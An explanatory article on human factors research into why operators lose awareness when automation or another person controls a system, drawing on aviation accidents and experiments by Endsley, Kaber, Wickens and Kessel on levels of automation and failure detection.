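# Why people lose track of a system when automation or another person controls it

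## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Automation means having a machine do some or all of a job that a person used to do. This is roughly the definition in the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an American study of air traffic control. By that definition an autopilot is automation, but a car's electric starter no longer is, because nobody now thinks of cranking an engine as a person's job. The person usually stays on as a supervisor, who watches the machine and steps in when it fails, and people are rather bad at this. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) cites many studies in which operators often took longer to intervene under automation than under manual control. People who have been supervising automation are less able to notice a failure, diagnose it and take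 over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. A common explanation is that people lose track of a system when they are not controlling it. In 2000 three researchers turned that explanation into a general rule that covers control by machines and by other people.

An icing incident in March 2001 illustrates the rule. An Embraer EMB-120, a twin-turboprop airliner of the US carrier Comair, was cruising at 17,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida, with the autopilot holding its altitude. The aircraft began to slow. A slower wing must meet the air at a steeper angle to give the same lift, so the autopilot kept trimming the nose up as the speed fell. The aircraft stayed level but got closer to a stall, until it dropped out of controlled flight. According to an account on the aviation website Cleared to Dream, the crew then disconnected the autopilot, but according to the trade publication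 AINonline's *icing and autopilot related incidents* (2009), it disconnected by itself. Either way, the pilots took over an aircraft whose control wheel they could hardly push forward, and they lost 7,000 feet before they came out of the cloud and could recover by looking outside.

According to AINonline, investigators also found that Comair's EMB-120 pilots habitually rested a leg against the trim wheel to feel it turn when the autopilot trimmed against ice. On this flight the nose rose by seven degrees, enough to turn the wheel 1.3 times. A pilot flying by hand would feel the change as a force in the arms. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), warns in its safety alert *Flying in Icing Conditions?* that continuous use of the autopilot can prevent pilots from detecting ice through changes in trim and control force. The alert cites the Cessna 208B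 handbook, which requires pilots of that light turboprop to disconnect the autopilot every ten minutes in icing to check for these changes.

Four years before the Florida incident, another Comair EMB-120 had crashed near Monroe, Michigan, and killed all 29 people on board. The autopilot was holding a left turn. According to *Embraer EMB-120RT*, an account by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right as the bank steepened through 23 degrees, but the bank kept growing. Past 45 degrees, the stall warning went off and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft then rolled rapidly to 140 degrees. In its report, *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), the NTSB concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have noticed that they needed more and more force to hold the turn, and would have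 understood that something was wrong with the aircraft.

That is a judgement about a hypothetical flight, and the accident had many other causes. The NTSB identified the FAA's certification and oversight as the probable cause, and also held that the crew should have recognised 150 knots with the flaps retracted as unsafe in icing, whether or not they saw any ice. The crew could also read the airspeed indicator, and Comair's own manual described a loss of 10 to 15 knots as a good indicator of ice at night. They may have missed this sign because they were not making the control decisions, could not feel the forces, had their attention elsewhere, or had no display of how hard the autopilot was working. An accident mixes these possible causes together, so the rule needs experiments that can separate them.

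### The claim of 2000

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and to what extent. Loss of awareness was one of the drawbacks for people that they wanted designers to weigh. They claimed that people tend to be less aware of changes in the environment or in a system's state when another agent, whether automation or a human, controls those changes than when they make the changes themselves. They cited earlier work to support this claim and ran no experiment of their own.

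The sentence claims more than the icing cases could support, even if nobody disputed them, because it puts a colleague in the same class as an autopilot. Two of the three authors had served on the panel behind the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), which drew a similar parallel. It said that air traffic controllers might lose authority to pilots who choose their own routes, or to automation, and that the two losses "may have equivalent human factors implications" for the design of the controllers' workstations. By 2000, this conjecture about design had become a statement about people in general.

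Parasuraman and his co-authors added a second reason why operators might lose track of a system. If a decision aid consistently picks the course of action and carries it out, the operator no longer weighs the information that leads to each decision, and may fail to keep up a good picture of its current state. This argument can give a different prediction from the rule about who makes the changes. For example, one person might be a pilot who flies by hand but obeys every cue from a guidance computer, and another a manager who chooses every route but lets a machine drive it. The rule predicts that the pilot should be better informed, because the pilot makes all the changes and the manager makes none. The second argument predicts the reverse, because the manager weighs far more information.

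The rule can also be read in a way that makes it true but barely worth testing, since someone who deliberately turns a knob knows that it has turned. The more interesting cases are unintended side effects of a person's own action and changes elsewhere in the system that nobody in the room caused. Some experiments test whether people detect a change they made themselves better than an identical change made by something else. Many more test whether people controlling a system notice a failure faster than people watching it, which is related to the claim in the 2000 sentence but not quite the same.

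### Awareness, and what automation takes over

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in a changing situation, what it means for one's goals, and what will probably happen next. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose account most researchers use, divides it into three levels: perception (registering the data), comprehension (understanding them), and projection (foreseeing what follows). For example, a pilot might notice that the airspeed has dropped by 12 knots, conclude that ice must be adding drag because the engines are delivering the same power, and foresee that the wing will stall if this continues. A pilot can succeed at one level and fail at the next, so an experiment that tests only perception won't detect the problem when a pilot can read out every number but can't tell what will happen next.

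Automation needs dividing up as well. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish four stages, according to the function that the machine takes over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The autopilot in the Florida case did the last two for pitch and left the ice to the crew, who had to look for it and work out what it was doing to the aircraft. Within each stage a machine can do more or less of the work, and for choosing and carrying out actions the usual yardstick is a ten-level scale. The National Research Council's 1998 version includes these steps:

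| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts alone, ignoring the human |

The panel warned that these levels are qualitative and relative, and did not intend them even as a strict ordering. This makes it hard to interpret a plot of awareness against level. A second difficulty is that the levels between 6 and 10 differ only in whether, and on whose initiative, the computer informs the human of what it has done. Going up the scale therefore takes away information as well as control. If awareness is worse at level 10 than at level 4, a designer cannot tell from the scale alone which of the two losses caused the difference.

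The 2000 paper also discusses two other problems with automation, complacency and skill loss, which people often confuse with loss of awareness. Complacency means checking the automation less often than its real failure rate warrants. Skill loss means that the operator can no longer do the job well by hand. Parasuraman's companion article of the same year, *Designing automation for human use*, also distinguishes these three problems from one another and from mental workload. A complacent pilot does not look at the airspeed. A pilot who has lost awareness may look at it but not understand what it means, and a pilot who has lost skill may understand it but botch the recovery. Complacency can also cause loss of awareness, because operators can't understand readings they haven't seen. Any of the three can make a takeover slow or clumsy, so researchers who only time takeovers measure the out-of-the-loop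 problem as a whole without identifying its cause.

### Measuring awareness

Some specialists doubt that anyone can measure awareness. Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* collects the papers of a 1995 conference on the problem. It opens with a commentary by Charles Billings of Ohio State University, who objected that nobody can measure an abstraction. He accepted, however, that investigators can study how people acquire awareness and what they come to know about the relevant parts of the situation. The usual measures do this, though each has its own weakness.

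Detection time is the time from the start of a change or failure to the person's report of it. It is objective and easy to collect, but it also depends on how sure people want to be before they report. The method of reporting can also favour either side of a comparison. If people report a failure by moving the controls, those who already have their hands on them have an advantage. If they report it by pressing a separate button, someone flying by hand may correct the disturbance without ever pressing it.

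A freeze probe measures what the person knows more directly. The experimenter stops the simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks about the situation, such as how fast an aircraft is going or which two aircraft will come into conflict next. Endsley's own technique, SAGAT, works this way, and its questions can cover all three levels of awareness. But it tests memory. An operator who knows where to look for a number, and so doesn't memorize it, will score badly. Someone who has just set the altitude by hand can answer correctly from memory without having looked at the display since.

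Self-ratings ask people how aware they felt. They are easy to collect but are the weakest evidence, because people do not know what they have missed. Van der Kleij and colleagues cite research in which people greatly overestimated their ability to detect changes.

The remaining measure, sensitivity or d′ (read "d-prime"), deals with the readiness to report. Take a series of trials, in some of which something changes and in some of which nothing does. The hit rate is the share of real changes that a person reports; the false-alarm rate is the share of no-change trials on which the person reports one anyway. Then

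d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. A person with 80% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. With 60% hits and the same 10% false alarms it is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. A score of zero means that the person cannot tell change from no change at all.

Someone who detects 80% of the changes but also reports a change on 30% of the no-change trials has a d′ of only about 1.4, slightly below that of the person who caught 60% and seldom raised a false alarm. A study that counted only hits would rank the first person higher. The formula assumes that a person's impressions on change and no-change trials follow normal curves of equal spread. It also needs many trials, which is a problem when studying an event like an engine failure that a pilot might meet once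 in a career.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose people who control a system score 2.1 and people who watch it score 1.5. We can attribute the difference to control itself only if the two groups match in three respects.

For a fair comparison, the person watching and the person in control need the same information. Billings passes on a distinction by another contributor, Richard Pew, between actual awareness and attainable awareness, which is the most a perfect observer could achieve with the information available. A pilot flying by hand through ice can feel the force on the control wheel, but a pilot watching an autopilot cannot, so the watcher's attainable awareness is lower. An experimenter can make the comparison fair by letting the watcher feel the controls move, or by having the controller fly from a keyboard that gives no feel.

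The watchers and controllers also need to face the same demand on their attention. Controlling a system forces a person to look at it, while a watcher can daydream or be given other work by the employer. But steering can also use up effort that a watcher could spend on scanning the dials. Attention makes a difference even when everyone is only watching. Van der Kleij and colleagues had 22 volunteers monitor a simulated ship that a computer held in position, and interrupted them on some runs. An aid that flagged changed values helped them recover their awareness after an interruption, but added to their workload on runs without interruptions. A study that gives a second task to the watchers but not the controllers will therefore produce a difference in awareness whether or not the rule of 2000 is true.

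Knowledge of the plan is easier to overlook. People who control a system know what they are about to do, so they know which changes to expect and when, and anything else stands out. A watcher who has not heard the plan must work it out from the changes. This may not have been the trouble at Monroe. Air traffic control had instructed the crew to turn left, so they knew the plan, and a slowly steepening left bank could at first have passed for the turn they were expecting. Experimenters can correct for the difference in knowledge by briefing the watchers on the plan beforehand.

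The yoked design is the standard way to approximate a fair test of the claim. One person controls the system while the computer records the run, and a second person then watches a replay and answers the same questions or reports the same failures. Both see the same events at the same times, so neither gets an easier run by chance. But the replay equalises only what was on the screen. The watcher doesn't feel the control stick, may pay less attention, and may not know what the first person was trying to do. Moving controls, a matched second task and a briefing can fix some of these differences. Showing people a replay of their own earlier run partly equalises knowledge of the plan, but they may remember what happened.

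## The view that taking part in decisions keeps people aware

Mica Endsley and her co-authors Esin Kiris and David Kaber argue that people lose awareness because accepting a machine's choice doesn't force them to evaluate what they see, as choosing an action themselves would. This is close to the second argument in the 2000 paper, that operators stop weighing the information behind each decision.

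Suppose a dispatcher has to choose between two roads for a lorry. She has to compare distances, weather and closing times, and decide which of them matter for this delivery. If she picks the coast road only because snow has closed the mountain pass, she knows at once to reconsider when she hears that the pass has reopened. Now suppose that a program picks the coast road and she clicks to accept it. She may read the same figures without asking how they affect the choice. If the program breaks down once the lorry is on the road, she has to start the comparison from scratch.

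In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, a 1997 paper on industrial process control, Kaber and Endsley call a person in the second role a passive information processor. People in this role watch what another controller does and agree or disagree with it. They scan the displays much as a monitor would, but they don't plan or carry out actions. The other controller can be a computer or another operator, so the argument, like the rule of 2000, covers colleagues as well as machines.

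If the argument is right, comprehension should suffer more than perception, because the passive person still sees the data. The loss should occur even if the displays are identical and the person watches them properly. Awareness should also depend heavily on who chooses the action, and much less on who carries it out.

### The link to memory research

Endsley's 1996 chapter *Automation and Situation Awareness* supports the argument with a finding from memory research called the generation effect, which is that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they read. In the classic experiments, reported in *The Generation Effect* (1978), Slamecka and Graf gave people pairs of words related by a rule, such as having the same meaning. Some people read the whole pair, for example "rapid" and "fast". Others saw "rapid" and the letter "f", and had to come up with "fast" themselves.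 On later tests, those who had produced the words remembered them better than those who had read them.

The effect is reliable but moderate. Bertsch and colleagues pooled 86 studies in 2007 and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations, which means the average score for produced words is higher than about 66% of the scores for read words.

In Slamecka and Graf's recognition tests, producing a word helped people recognise that word but not the cue word, which they had only read. By analogy, the dispatcher should remember well that she chose the coast road, but it isn't clear that she should also remember when the pass closes. Endsley's argument depends on the benefit extending to the information used to make the choice. This is plausible, since weighing a fact takes more thought than reading a cue, but the word-list experiments don't establish that it happens in control rooms.

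The generation effect could also distort the results of freeze probes, because these test memory. People who made the decisions may score higher than watchers who could have found the same answers on the screen.

### The navigation experiment

Endsley and Kiris put the argument to the test in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey, and most of them had the help of an expert system, a program that uses stored specialist knowledge to recommend a decision. The experiment compared five levels of control:

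- The participant decided without help.
- The system recommended and the participant decided.
- The system decided but needed the participant's consent to act.
- The system decided and acted unless the participant vetoed it.
- The system decided and acted alone.

The expert system then failed, and Endsley and Kiris timed how long people took to decide without it. They also asked them questions about the situation to measure their awareness.

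Awareness was lower with the automation, and low awareness was associated with slow decisions after the failure. The size of the loss in awareness depended considerably on how much control people had kept. One would expect this pattern if people's understanding fades when they accept recommendations.

According to Endsley's 1996 chapter, people's comprehension fell but their perception did not. People who had worked with the automation still knew the basic data, but they had a weaker grasp of what the data meant for their goals. Endsley and Kiris's experiment therefore gives no evidence that people notice less when a machine is in control. Yet most readers would take the wording of the rule of 2000, "less aware of changes", to mean that people miss more of them.

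The main reason to blame passive processing is that the participants' perception stayed intact. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society in London, Endsley lists three ways automation can reduce awareness: people monitor badly, get different feedback, or process information passively. If the participants had stopped watching the screen, or if poor feedback had withheld data from them, their perception should have fallen. Passive processing is therefore the most likely of the three, and Endsley and Kiris reached the same conclusion.

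This argument by elimination has gaps. Finding no difference in perception may only mean that the perception questions were too easy. Practice could also explain the decision times, because people who had decided without help all along had practised deciding, while the others had practised it less or not at all. Someone whose adviser has just failed may also take longer out of caution. The link between low awareness and slow decisions fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but a lack of practice could cause both.

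### An accident that fits the pattern

In her talk, Endsley uses the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995 to show how people can have the facts without understanding them. The crew had left Miami an hour and a half late. Close to Cali they accepted a different runway, so they had to reprogram the flight management system, the computer that steers the aircraft along a stored route. They wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their map marked with an "R". In the computer's database, "R" stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft banked left, away from Cali.

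The crew took more than a minute to notice that they were off course and then spent several minutes working out what had happened. Endsley classifies those minutes as a loss of comprehension. The pilots turned back towards Cali and kept descending. They knew their altitude, but nothing indicates that they knew how close the mountains were. A ground proximity warning came too late to save them.

The crash fits Endsley's distinction between perception and comprehension well, but it fits the rule of 2000 badly. The crew had chosen to fly to Rozo and had typed the command that caused the unintended turn, so they were still largely involved in the decision. They lacked a check on whether the computer would do what they intended. Endsley lists inconsistent names on maps and in the database, a display that showed no terrain, time pressure and other tasks among the contributing factors. Any of these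 could have delayed a crew that had made every decision itself.

### When the machine chose and people understood more

Four years after the navigation experiment, Endsley and Kaber published one with the opposite result. They built a ten-level scale from four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and carrying it out. Each level assigns each function to the human, the computer, or both. Their *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that awareness was higher when the computer selected the option, alone or with the human. In 1997, Kaber and Endsley had described what appears to be the same experiment, with more detail on the individual levels.

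Thirty university students played a kind of video game in which boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of the screen at different speeds. The students earned points for eliminating boxes before they reached the centre and lost points for any that reached it. A half-eliminated box earned nothing. There were always more boxes than anyone could eliminate, so the students needed a strategy.

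The students played four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to play by hand for a minute. In the other two, the game froze three times for SAGAT questions about all three levels of awareness. Only the answers to the comprehension questions, which covered which boxes had priority and how much of the work on them was done, differed significantly between levels of automation.

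| Level | Generates options | Selects | Carries out | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Human | Human | Human | Lower |
| 2. Action Support | Human | Human | Both | Lower |
| 3. Batch Processing | Human | Human | Computer | Lower |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Human | Both | Lower |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Human | Computer | Lower |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Higher |
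| 7. Rigid System | Computer | Human | Computer | Lower |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Computer | Computer | Higher |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Higher |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Higher |

Several of these levels differ in a single function, which makes them a good test of Endsley's argument. Levels 5, 6 and 8 differ only in who selects. Comprehension was lower at level 5, where the human selects alone, than at the other two. Levels 7 and 9 also differ only in who selects, and comprehension was again lower when the human did it. Even under full automation, when the students had no part in the game, they understood it better than when they played it by hand.

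Kaber and Endsley attribute this to workload, suggesting that students who had to select boxes as well as monitor and plan may have had too little time left to perceive them. The 1999 paper partly supports this explanation, since workload was lower when the computer selected. But too little time to perceive the boxes should also have lowered the perception scores, which did not differ significantly. Students may have had time to see the boxes but not to work out which mattered. Alternatively, students who watched the computer pick boxes may have inferred the priorities from its choices.

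When the computer failed, students also unexpectedly took longest to regain control, and then dealt with fewer boxes, after working at Batch Processing and Automated Decision Making (levels 3 and 8). At both levels, boxes went into a queue in advance and the computer worked through it. Kaber and Endsley think the students were focused on future boxes and so not on the present state of the game, including the computer's failure.

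At both Batch Processing and Action Support, the human generates all the options and selects among them. Students recovered better at Action Support, where they also did some of the carrying out, selecting one box at a time. If making decisions keeps people aware, students should have recovered well at Batch Processing. At Automated Decision Making, students understood the game comparatively well during the awareness trials but recovered badly in the failure trials. Better comprehension therefore didn't bring a faster takeover in this experiment, although the two had occurred together in the navigation experiment.

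The comparison of levels 5, 6 and 8 contradicts the simple version of the view, that choosing an action always improves understanding, but it leaves room for a weaker version. Choosing makes people evaluate information, but it also takes time and effort, and in a game with too many boxes this may harm understanding more than the evaluation helps it. A driver with time to think about a route might gain from choosing it, while a student with a screen full of boxes might gain from having the choice taken over. This explanation would reconcile the two experiments, but it was made after the fact, and testing it would take an experiment that varies time pressure independently of who chooses.

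Kaber's doctoral dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, reports another result that fits this view poorly. Thirty people did a similar control task at one of several levels of automation while also watching a gauge. Kaber varied the share of time they spent under automation from none to all, with manual control for the rest. This share had little effect on awareness compared with the level of automation, although one would expect awareness to fall as people spent less time in control if it depended on taking part. The share of time mainly affected how hard people felt they were working and how well they watched the gauge.

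### The four sources behind the rule

The 2000 paper cites four works for its rule. None of them tested it directly by comparing how well people detect changes they make themselves with how well they detect identical changes made by another person or automation.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) came closest to testing the rule, because they varied how much of the deciding people did. But they measured how well people understood the situation and how fast they decided after a failure. They did not test whether people detected the same change more often when they had made it themselves. The study therefore supports the rule only if people who understand a situation less well are also less aware of changes in it.

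Endsley's 1996 chapter is a review that describes the navigation experiment again, so it adds no separate evidence on that point. It also reports that perception did not fall. The experiment is the strongest support for the rule, but the chapter's description of it is narrower than the rule.

The third source is a study of telerobots, which are robots that a person operates from a distance. Kaber, Onal and Endsley (1999) had people operate a simulated telerobot at different levels of automation and measured performance, awareness and workload. The levels differ simultaneously in who decides, who carries out the action and how much work is left for the human, so a difference in awareness between levels can't be traced to who made the changes. The study also did not compare changes people made themselves with the same changes made by something or someone else.

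Sarter and Woods (1995) argue instead that people lose track of automation because it changes its own behaviour without clearly showing them the change. Their argument covers only changes the automation makes, and they don't compare these with a matched set of changes people make themselves.

The rule also covers cases where the other agent is a human, but in all four works it is a machine. The idea that a colleague has the same effect is part of Kaber and Endsley's definition of the passive information processor. It may well be right, but the 2000 paper was not based on an experiment.

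The rule may still be true. It was written for designers and summed up in a sentence what many specialists believed. But people who cite it as an experimental finding are mistaken, because its sources contain no such finding.

### Intermediate levels as the remedy

If making decisions keeps people aware, designers should not fully automate a system. They could leave some of the decisions to the human and give the rest of the work to the machine. Endsley and Kaber proposed this, and they developed their scale to find out which division of the work is best.

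Students dealt with the most boxes at Action Support and Batch Processing, intermediate levels at which they made the decisions and the computer helped to carry them out. They did much better at these levels than by hand. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that this benefit held only while the automation was working, and that people recovered worse from a failure if the automation had taken over carrying out the task.

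When human and computer both generated options, performance was worse than when either did so alone. This is a problem for the remedy of keeping the human involved, which many people would take to mean a system that offers suggestions to a human who has their own ideas. According to Kaber and Endsley, students missed the most boxes when they played by hand and the fewest at the Rigid System and Automated Decision Making levels. Neither of those two levels was the one at which they dealt with the most boxes.

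Action Support comes closest to what Endsley and Kaber were looking for. Students performed well at this level, and they recovered well because they still took part in each action. But their comprehension scores were in the lower group. The higher group included one level at which person and system really share the choice, Blended Decision Making, but also full automation. Kaber and Endsley count better understanding among the benefits of their approach, although the students did not need an intermediate level to get it.

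By the time of her London talk, Endsley was describing people who queued tasks in advance as the "most out-of-the-loop", because they were the slowest to recover from failures. Yet in Batch Processing, these people had made every decision. She now treated being in the loop as a matter of acting from moment to moment as well as making decisions. That is a sensible reading of the failure results, but it differs somewhat from the view that she, Kiris and Kaber started with.

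Later work gives the remedy qualified support. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns designers against automating whatever they can, and says that turning people from active controllers into passive monitors can be problematic. But it also concludes that the benefits of dividing a task between human and machine depend on the context and on how the designer divides it. An active controller makes decisions, handles the controls and has to look at the screen, so the warning about passive monitors doesn't show that making decisions is what keeps people aware.

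*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes an assumption among researchers that a medium level of automation, which keeps the human partly in the loop, gives most of the benefit of automation without the loss of awareness and skill. Few studies had examined this systematically, and their results were mixed. Endsley and Kaber's results suggest one reason, which is that "medium" covers a person who plans everything and then waits, a person who weighs their own options against a computer's, and a person who picks from a list that the computer wrote. A designer who wants operators to take over quickly should probably worry less about the system's level of automation than about whether the operator still has something to do when the system fails.

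## The view that controlling a system gives information that watching does not

Endsley assumes that someone who accepts a machine's choice has the same data as someone who makes the choice. Researchers who studied how people steer moving systems had already argued that the person in control has more information. A controller knows what input the system has just received, can try further inputs to see how it responds, and can feel the control move, while a watcher may see only the output. Laurence Young argued in 1969 that people in control are more sensitive to malfunctions, and Wickens and Kessel gave possible reasons in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (1977). Wickens later co-wrote the 2000 paper, which oddly does not cite this work in support of its rule.

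On this view, a watcher can pay full attention, think hard about everything on the screen, and still notice a failure later than a controller would. Giving the watcher the information that a controller gets from controlling the system should reduce this delay.

### What a watcher cannot work out

In a hypothetical system, a stick moves a cursor across a screen. Normally, the stick sets the cursor's speed, at 2 centimetres per second for each unit of push. After a failure, it sets the cursor's acceleration instead, at 2 centimetres per second squared for each unit. Someone pushes the stick by one unit for one second, then lets it spring back to the centre.

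The controller expects the cursor to travel 2 cm and stop. Instead, it accelerates throughout the one-second push, covering only 1 cm (½ × 2 × 1²) but reaching a speed of 2 cm per second. When the controller releases the stick, the cursor stops accelerating but keeps that speed, so it is at 3 cm after two seconds and still moving.

The residual is the observed output minus the predicted output:

| Time since the push began | Predicted position | Observed position | Residual |
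|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1 cm | 0.25 cm | −0.75 cm |
| 1 s | 2 cm | 1 cm | −1 cm |
| 1.5 s | 2 cm | 2 cm | 0 cm |
| 2 s | 2 cm | 3 cm | +1 cm |
| 3 s | 2 cm | 5 cm | +3 cm |

At 1.5 seconds the cursor is passing the point where it should have stopped, so someone who checks its position only then will find nothing wrong. At every other time in the table, the controller has evidence of a failure.

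A watcher who can't see the stick can see where the cursor is but can't calculate where it should be, because that depends on the stick input. If the controller had eased the stick from zero to one unit over the first second and then held it there, a working system would also have put the cursor at 1 cm after one second, 3 cm after two and 5 cm after three. The watcher therefore can't tell from the screen alone whether the system failed or the controller moved the stick differently.

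Engineers build automatic fault detectors on the same principle. Willsky's *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (1984) treats residual-based methods as one of two main classes of methods for detecting sudden changes. Wickens and Kessel suppose that people do something similar, though less exactly. A person has a rough idea of how the system normally responds and how much that response varies, compares this with the current response, and adds up the discrepancies until there is enough evidence to report a failure. Someone who knows the inputs can expect a narrower range of outputs, so a smaller discrepancy will stand out.

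In practice, watchers usually know more than the one in the example. Some displays show only the error, which is the distance between the cursor and its target. A pursuit display shows the cursor and the target separately, so a watcher can guess that the controller is trying to move the cursor to the target. Wickens and Kessel accept this, but point out that the watcher still can't easily tell whether the cursor moved because the controller corrected an error or because something else disturbed it.

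Noise can also reduce the controller's advantage. If gusts of wind routinely move the cursor by a centimetre either way, a residual of −1 cm is weak evidence of a failure. Renwick Curry and Arye Ephrath allowed for this in a model of when watchers do better than controllers. *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* (Micalizzi, 1981) summarises the model and lists a residual with a weak signal and a lot of noise as one of the conditions that favour watchers.

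A controller who suspects a failure can test for it. In the example, one brief tap on the stick would be enough, because a working cursor stops after a tap and a failed one keeps drifting. A watcher has to wait until the controller makes a revealing movement. If the cursor is at rest and nobody touches the stick, the working system and the failed one look identical. Thomas Sheridan, who also helped write the 2000 rule, had this sort of test in mind in 1976 when he recommended manual control when "identification signals" from the operator allow quick adaptation.

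But controlling can also hide a failure. A controller who adapts quickly keeps the cursor close to the target, so the screen looks normal and the only sign of trouble is that the hand moves differently. Psychologists had found that when what people feel conflicts with what they see, they give less weight to what they feel. Wickens and Kessel cite McDonnell, who had noticed people adapting to a change without reporting it.

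### The Illinois experiments

Young had already found that when he suddenly changed how a control worked, people watching took two to five times as long to detect the change as people in control. But his watchers saw the tracking error of another person, who was adapting to the change. Each successful correction reduced the error on the screen, leaving the watchers with less evidence of the change.

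At the University of Illinois, Wickens and Kessel replaced the other person with an autopilot. They recruited five male students from basic flight training courses and had each work in two modes. In manual mode, the student used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target that wandered around a small screen, while random disturbances pushed the cursor about. In monitoring mode, the student watched the autopilot do the tracking.

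The failures resembled the one in the example, but were less complete. The joystick normally set a mixture of speed and acceleration, with a weight of 0.3 on acceleration. At a failure, this weight jumped to 0.9. The students reported failures in both modes by pressing a trigger on the stick, so a student in control couldn't score merely by correcting the error. After six seconds without a report, the system returned to normal and the failure counted as a miss.

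An autopilot that tracked much better or worse than the students would have made the comparison unfair. Wickens and Kessel gave theirs a gain, which determined how strongly it corrected an error, and a time delay, which imitated human reaction time. They used the same gain for everybody but adjusted the delay for each student until the autopilot's error matched the student's. In a later experiment they also added a small random component, since human control is never perfectly regular.

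The match held only while the system was working. After a failure, the students changed how they moved the stick, but the autopilot did not change its behavior. The error therefore grew larger on the watchers' screen than on the controllers', which gave the watchers better visual evidence of the failure.

All five students nevertheless detected failures faster when they were in control, but they were also less accurate. With no other task to do, they caught an average of 48% of the failures when controlling and 69% when watching. They raised false alarms in 12% of the failure-free intervals when controlling and 14% when watching. These averages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2 for controlling and 1.6 for watching. Wickens and Kessel used a different measure of sensitivity because there were few failures to analyse, and they describe the controllers as "only slightly less accurate". That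 seems to understate the difference, since every student caught more failures when watching.

The controllers raised slightly fewer false alarms. This is evidence against haste, the usual explanation for a faster but less accurate result, because hasty people should raise more.

The timing of the detections suggests a better explanation. In manual mode, many came in the first second or two after the failure, and the rest came more slowly. In monitoring mode, they came at a steadier rate. Wickens and Kessel think that the controllers first noticed a change in their own hand movements as they worked harder to keep the cursor on the target. If they missed this brief signal, they had to rely on the screen, where their corrections had already reduced the error. The watchers never had the early signal, but the evidence on their screen stayed strong.

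Recordings of the stick fit this account. The students moved it faster after a failure, before they reported anything, and faster movement soon after a failure was modestly correlated with quicker reports. However, the error on the screen predicted the speed of the reports better than the stick movement did. The recordings also cannot show whether the students felt that their hands were moving faster or knew it because they were moving them.

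Inattention can't easily explain why the watchers were slow. Each trial lasted two and a half minutes and contained four or six failures, or about one every half-minute, so the students had little time to get bored and good reason to keep looking. The experiment is therefore a good test of the information view, but it doesn't represent a cockpit well, because an autopilot may work without trouble for months.

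### Skill that carries over to watching

Because each student did both jobs, his experience of controlling may have helped him when he watched. To find out, Kessel and Wickens gave the two jobs to different people in *The Internal Model*. They divided eighteen male students into three groups, each of which worked for two sessions of three days. One group controlled in the first session and watched in the second. Another watched and then controlled. The third watched in both sessions, to show how much people improve when they practice only watching.

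In the first session, the students who controlled were faster and more accurate than those who watched, so this result doesn't have the earlier one's trade-off between speed and accuracy. When Kessel and Wickens combined speed and accuracy into one score, the gap was roughly five times as large as among the five student pilots. It was larger because the controllers did better than before, while the watchers did about the same. Kessel and Wickens suggest that people who keep switching between the two jobs still rely on visual cues when they control, and so neglect what they could learn from their own movements. That may be right, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result, and the groups were small.

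In the second session, students who had controlled first were better at watching than students who had watched first. The group that watched throughout did not improve from one session to the next, so familiarity with the laboratory probably doesn't explain the difference. Students who had watched first had only a small advantage on their first day of controlling, which was not statistically reliable and was gone by the second day.

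The former controllers were no longer moving the stick and had no better access to the autopilot's inputs than anyone else, so their advantage must have come from something they had learned. They may have had a better idea of how the working system responds, or known what a failure looks like. Someone who has struggled with a cursor that keeps overshooting the target might recognise the same overshooting when an autopilot has trouble controlling the cursor. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, conclude that watchers with manual experience rely on different perceptual cues from watchers without it.

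Learning explained only part of the difference. In the second session, the students who were now controlling still detected failures better than the former controllers who were now watching. Controlling therefore seems to help both by supplying information at the time and by teaching people what to expect later.

The rule of 2000 covers only the benefit people get while they are in control, because it compares changes by who is making them now. The benefit that lasts afterward could matter more to an airline or a power company. Pilots who flew by hand for years before supervising an autopilot resemble the students who controlled first, while pilots who have supervised autopilots from the start resemble the group that only watched. If the Illinois result holds outside the laboratory, studies of experienced pilots will underestimate how much the next generation misses.

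### Which information helps controllers

If controllers and watchers rely on different information, different distractions should harm their performance. In the study of the five student pilots, each student also had to keep an unstable marker centred with his other hand. This second tracking task harmed detection about equally in both modes. In an earlier version with three people, reported in a conference paper also called *The effects of participatory mode and task workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977), the advantage of controlling grew as the extra work increased. In the transfer experiment, the same kind of task harmed the controllers more. These results vary so much between small samples that each is weak evidence on its own.

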